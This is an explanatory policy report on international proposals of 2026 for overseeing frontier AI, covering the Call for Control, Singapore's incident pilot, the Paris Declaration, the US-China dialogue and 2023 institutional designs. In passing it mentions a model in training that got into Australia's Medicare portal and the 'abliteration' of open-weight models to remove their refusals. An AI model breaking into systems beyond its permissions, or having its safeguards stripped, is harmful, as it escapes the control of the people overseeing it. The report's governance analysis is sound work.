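The pilot attracted 44 applications to 17 regulators. Each regulator checked the proposals against its own criteria and considered whether it had the staff to support a trial. Eight companies then began writing test plans with the regulators, according to Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*. JD Supra reports that none wrote a plan that satisfied every country involved, so no tests took place.

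Many of these 44 proposals failed at the first stage, where a regulator could turn one down for lack of interest or staff, so the figure is not a count of dangerous products that regulators stopped. The eight companies that got further had to meet several sets of rules with one plan. Orbis avoids this problem by letting each country decide on its own schedule, so a drug can be approved in Canada while Brazil is still examining it.

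In October 2020, GFIN invited applications for a second round with 23 regulators and promised new tools to make applying easier (GFIN's *Global Financial Innovation Network invites firms to participate in cross-border testing* (2020)). This time the Bank of Lithuania and the Ontario Securities Commission were the lead regulators.

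## The proposals of autumn 2026 for international review of AI

In October 2026, Singapore proposed that governments start with a pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. The financial regulators in GFIN had also started with a pilot, and when it produced no tests, they changed their procedures and tried again. Before Singapore made its proposal, Finland and Norway had asked UN members to consider a permanent institution. In November, France got governments and AI companies to sign a joint declaration.

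### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with other leaders. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
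- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, as part of protocols that the companies would write. The leaders did not ask governments to require the tests by law, so it is unclear who would make them mandatory. They also did not specify who would choose the evaluators, or whether a model used only by its developer's staff counts as "deployed". A model still in training, like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal, would probably not count.

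According to Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch. They included Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and both the president and prime minister of Finland. Among the other countries were Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by the day after the launch. By late October, 11 countries had added their support, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone.

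Most signatories use frontier models but have no major developer of their own. They have good reason to want a say, but little power over the companies. Only five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories, so the Call's supporters would also need outside help with testing.

### Who would notice that a model had crossed a threshold

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Anews reports. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency leaves the approval of reactor designs to national regulators, such as those that examined the EPR. If the IAEA finds that a country has breached its obligations, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

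The comparison with the IAEA is weaker for verification. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and seal its containers, but a model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original. An AI inspectorate would probably have to track something physical, such as specialised chips, or rely on developers' records.

Capability thresholds also differ from the EU's threshold for computing power, which a developer can predict a model will cross before training ends. Nobody can be sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it, so whoever tests first has a lot of control over when the states meet. Currently the developer tests first, followed by American agencies and sometimes AISI. The Call would not clearly oblige any of them to tell the institution what they find.

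Governments might meet before the release if the testers reported a result immediately, but if the testers waited as long as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, the model would by then have been on the market for more than three weeks. The Call also leaves open what the governments could do once they met. They might agree to delay the release, or they might only exchange information and warn their banks and hospitals. The more limited response would also be useful, but it would require much less than a new UN institution.

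### The October meeting

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October to take the Call forward. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that 22 countries and the European Commission took part. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a Romanian article that draws on the Norwegian government's account, puts the number at 31 countries. By then 31 countries had endorsed the Call, so one of the reports may have given the number of supporters instead of participants.

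The governments discussed managing risks together, setting common rules, and how all countries could come to trust the safety of frontier models. The main practical result was an agreement that experts from interested countries would study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

Moldova took part while dealing with a large cyberattack that its authorities thought was probably carried out with the help of AI. According to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate, în urma atacului cibernetic*, President Maia Sandu stressed that countries need access to defensive tools and expertise. A review of the next model would not have helped Moldova during the attack, so the Call's request for shared expertise may matter more to a small state in that position than its request for an institution.

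### Singapore's case for a small pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had signed the Call, but at the October meeting he argued against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". He suggested that a few interested countries agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They could then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework once they knew what worked.

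Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures, including near misses that no rule requires them to report. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* quotes a post in which he compared these near misses with those in aviation, which investigators study to prevent accidents.

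Pooling reports could make each country more likely to learn about a failure. Suppose each of ten countries independently has a 5 per cent chance of encountering a particular kind of failure in a given month. A country that relies on its own experience has a 5 per cent chance of learning about it. If all ten share what they see, the chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If they notice only half of the failures they encounter, that chance falls to 22 per cent.

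That last figure may be closer to reality. Australia itself missed the Medicare breach, so a pilot that collected reports only from users and governments would have missed it too, and developers would have to take part. Warnings also have to reach the right people. The public did not hear about the FAA's estimate of further 737 MAX crashes until after the second crash.

The pilot would examine past incidents, so it wouldn't count as a review before release. Testers could still use its reports to decide what to look for in the next model. Unlike joint testing, the pilot could begin without the consent of the US government or any developer, since countries already have some incidents of their own to report.

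### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners, in person and by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which includes a list of signatories.

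Policymakers, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. They expect the Network, which has so far practised mainly on public models, to help make test methods and results more comparable. They set no date for the framework and did not promise to apply it before models are released.

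The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository for them. This could greatly help countries with no testing institute, which depend heavily on AISI's publications. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive". A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would be very useful to a foreign government, but a developer or security agency would want to withhold it. Without a publication deadline, results could also continue to appear after a model's release.

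Developers made a fairly firm promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already shows some models to AISI and withholds others could probably keep that promise without changing anything. It could also argue that a request from its home government to withhold a model from foreign testers, like the one in September, was an existing arrangement.

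Another passage commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. How much this adds depends on how strict and binding each country's standards are.

The declaration goes further than the Call does on models still in development. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover the kind of model that got into the Medicare portal, if someone noticed what it was doing, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models. The developers only acknowledged the risk that people will remove the safeguards from these copies, for example by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses requests.

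### Alerts, whistleblowers and damage abroad

The declaration's third commitment is to share information on serious incidents and on early signs of serious harm. Signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and build rapid alert systems on existing arrangements, such as those for cyberattacks. Unlike the EU's code, the declaration sets no deadline for an alert. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to create a new body for this.

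Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These might have helped the OpenAI employees who knew about the DSEwiki episode. But a channel in one country would need to pass warnings to the others, and the declaration does not explain how it would do so.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports a commitment to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The wording is more cautious, since policymakers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that do this. One stated aim is to give AI companies legal certainty. It is doubtful whether an attack on one bank in Barbados, the case Mottley raised in Bridgetown, would count as large-scale.

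### Who signed in Paris

The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Dutch list of nine governments appears to include at least one by mistake. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the day after the meeting that his government had held back from joining the document. The nine are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the list may only record who took part. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI to the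 nine other companies. It is therefore unclear whether the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone signed.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, which remains open to new signatories, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The list of participants that France published includes nobody from the EU's institutions.

### The objection that it lacks teeth

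Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed on no common level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties. Neither the French government nor the companies seem to have replied publicly to CeSIA.

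The criticism fairly describes the text. A company could sign it, decide for itself that outside testing was not "appropriate" for its next model, and release the model on schedule without penalty. Only the risk to its reputation might stop it.

In the declaration's defence, three of the most important American developers signed it when their own government did not. Some of them would probably not have signed a text with penalties, and the governments in Paris could not have enforced one in the United States. Reporters and campaigners can now compare what the companies do with what they promised. This will be easier for disclosure, where the promise has few conditions, than for outside testing.

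### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump, who dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", objects in principle to an institution like the one proposed in the Call. But his government talks to other countries about AI. It sent Bessent to Paris, and its officials met their Chinese counterparts on 20 September, the day before the Call, and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

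Those talks led to a separate arrangement between the two countries. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

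The dialogue includes the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models and whose governments were missing from both the Call and the Paris Declaration. An incident channel could help each government avoid mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not by itself give either government access to the other's unreleased models. Every other country would also have to learn of incidents from one of the two, so Kenya or Moldova could be harmed by an incident that the United States and China had already discussed.

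### Japan, Britain and the EU

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Paris meeting that countries share the goal of safe frontier AI but may take different approaches, including to oversight. She wants governments to make better use of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles that the G7 began under Japanese leadership in 2023, and she plans to host an AI summit soon. She supports joint testing and information-sharing, but her position leaves no room for one international body that tells national regulators how to do their work.

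The G7, whose members include both Japan and the United States, could provide another option. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement from the digital ministers' meeting on 20 October raised the possibility of a high-level expert group on frontier AI. A chair can issue such a statement without every member's agreement, so the statement is weak evidence that the United States would join the group.

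Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise in Paris and said AI would be at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, so an agreement there would reach most of the countries that stayed out of the Call. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. Britain has also been working with Norway, one of the Call's founders. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers AI security and international governance.

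On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Some members have also made proposals for the EU itself. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia want an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents, and that Hungary has proposed national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Contact points cost little and would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Hungary also wants a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, which would partly address the American concern about leaks.

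### Two academic designs from 2023

Researchers had worked out much more detailed versions of these ideas three years earlier. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration cites this earlier work, but some of the same people were involved. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the Paris meeting, co-wrote a 2023 paper on international institutions for AI.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible bodies. A commission of experts would try to establish scientific agreement on risks and benefits, much like the scientific panel on AI that the UN set up in 2025. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to beneficial AI, and a research project would give leading scientists the computing power and model access they need to work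 on safety. The institution in the Call is closest to the governance organisation.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country would therefore have a commercial reason to regulate its developers properly, even if most of the harm from their AI fell abroad.

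This design avoids the hardest problem in the dispute over AISI, because the organisation would not need access to any model. Its weakness is that the organisation would examine only the regulator and rely on it to examine the product. Aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits how well countries oversee safety. Those audits began long before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, but the FAA still missed the danger of MCAS. An auditor might well notice that an office is short of staff, but is unlikely to find a fault in one aircraft.

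The trade ban would also be hard to use against the United States. If it refused certification, other countries would have to give up American AI products that their companies and public services already rely on. Probably only a large group of countries acting together could enforce the ban.

| Proposal | What it would examine | When | Who would do it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call: testing by companies | Frontier models | Before deployment | Companies and qualified evaluators; who picks them is open | Open |
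| Call: UN institution | Compliance with standards | Open, with meetings when AI crosses a threshold | Open | Set standards, enable verification, convene states; the rest is open |
| Singapore's pilot | Incidents and near misses | Afterwards | Interested countries and other parties | Share information |
| Paris Declaration | Models and incidents | Open | Developers, governments and independent evaluators | No penalties |
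| US–China dialogue | Incidents, among other matters | Open | The two governments | Open |
| Trager and colleagues | National rules and enforcement | Before certification | International organisation | Refuse certification, which leads to trade restrictions |
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | Compliance with standards | Open | International organisation | Set standards and perhaps monitor |

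None of the proposals includes a standstill like the EU's for draft technical rules. A standstill would give affected countries a fixed period to review a model, or even just a summary of its test results, before release. The experts following up on the October meeting could add one without resolving the dispute over a UN institution, but they would need the United States or the developers to agree.
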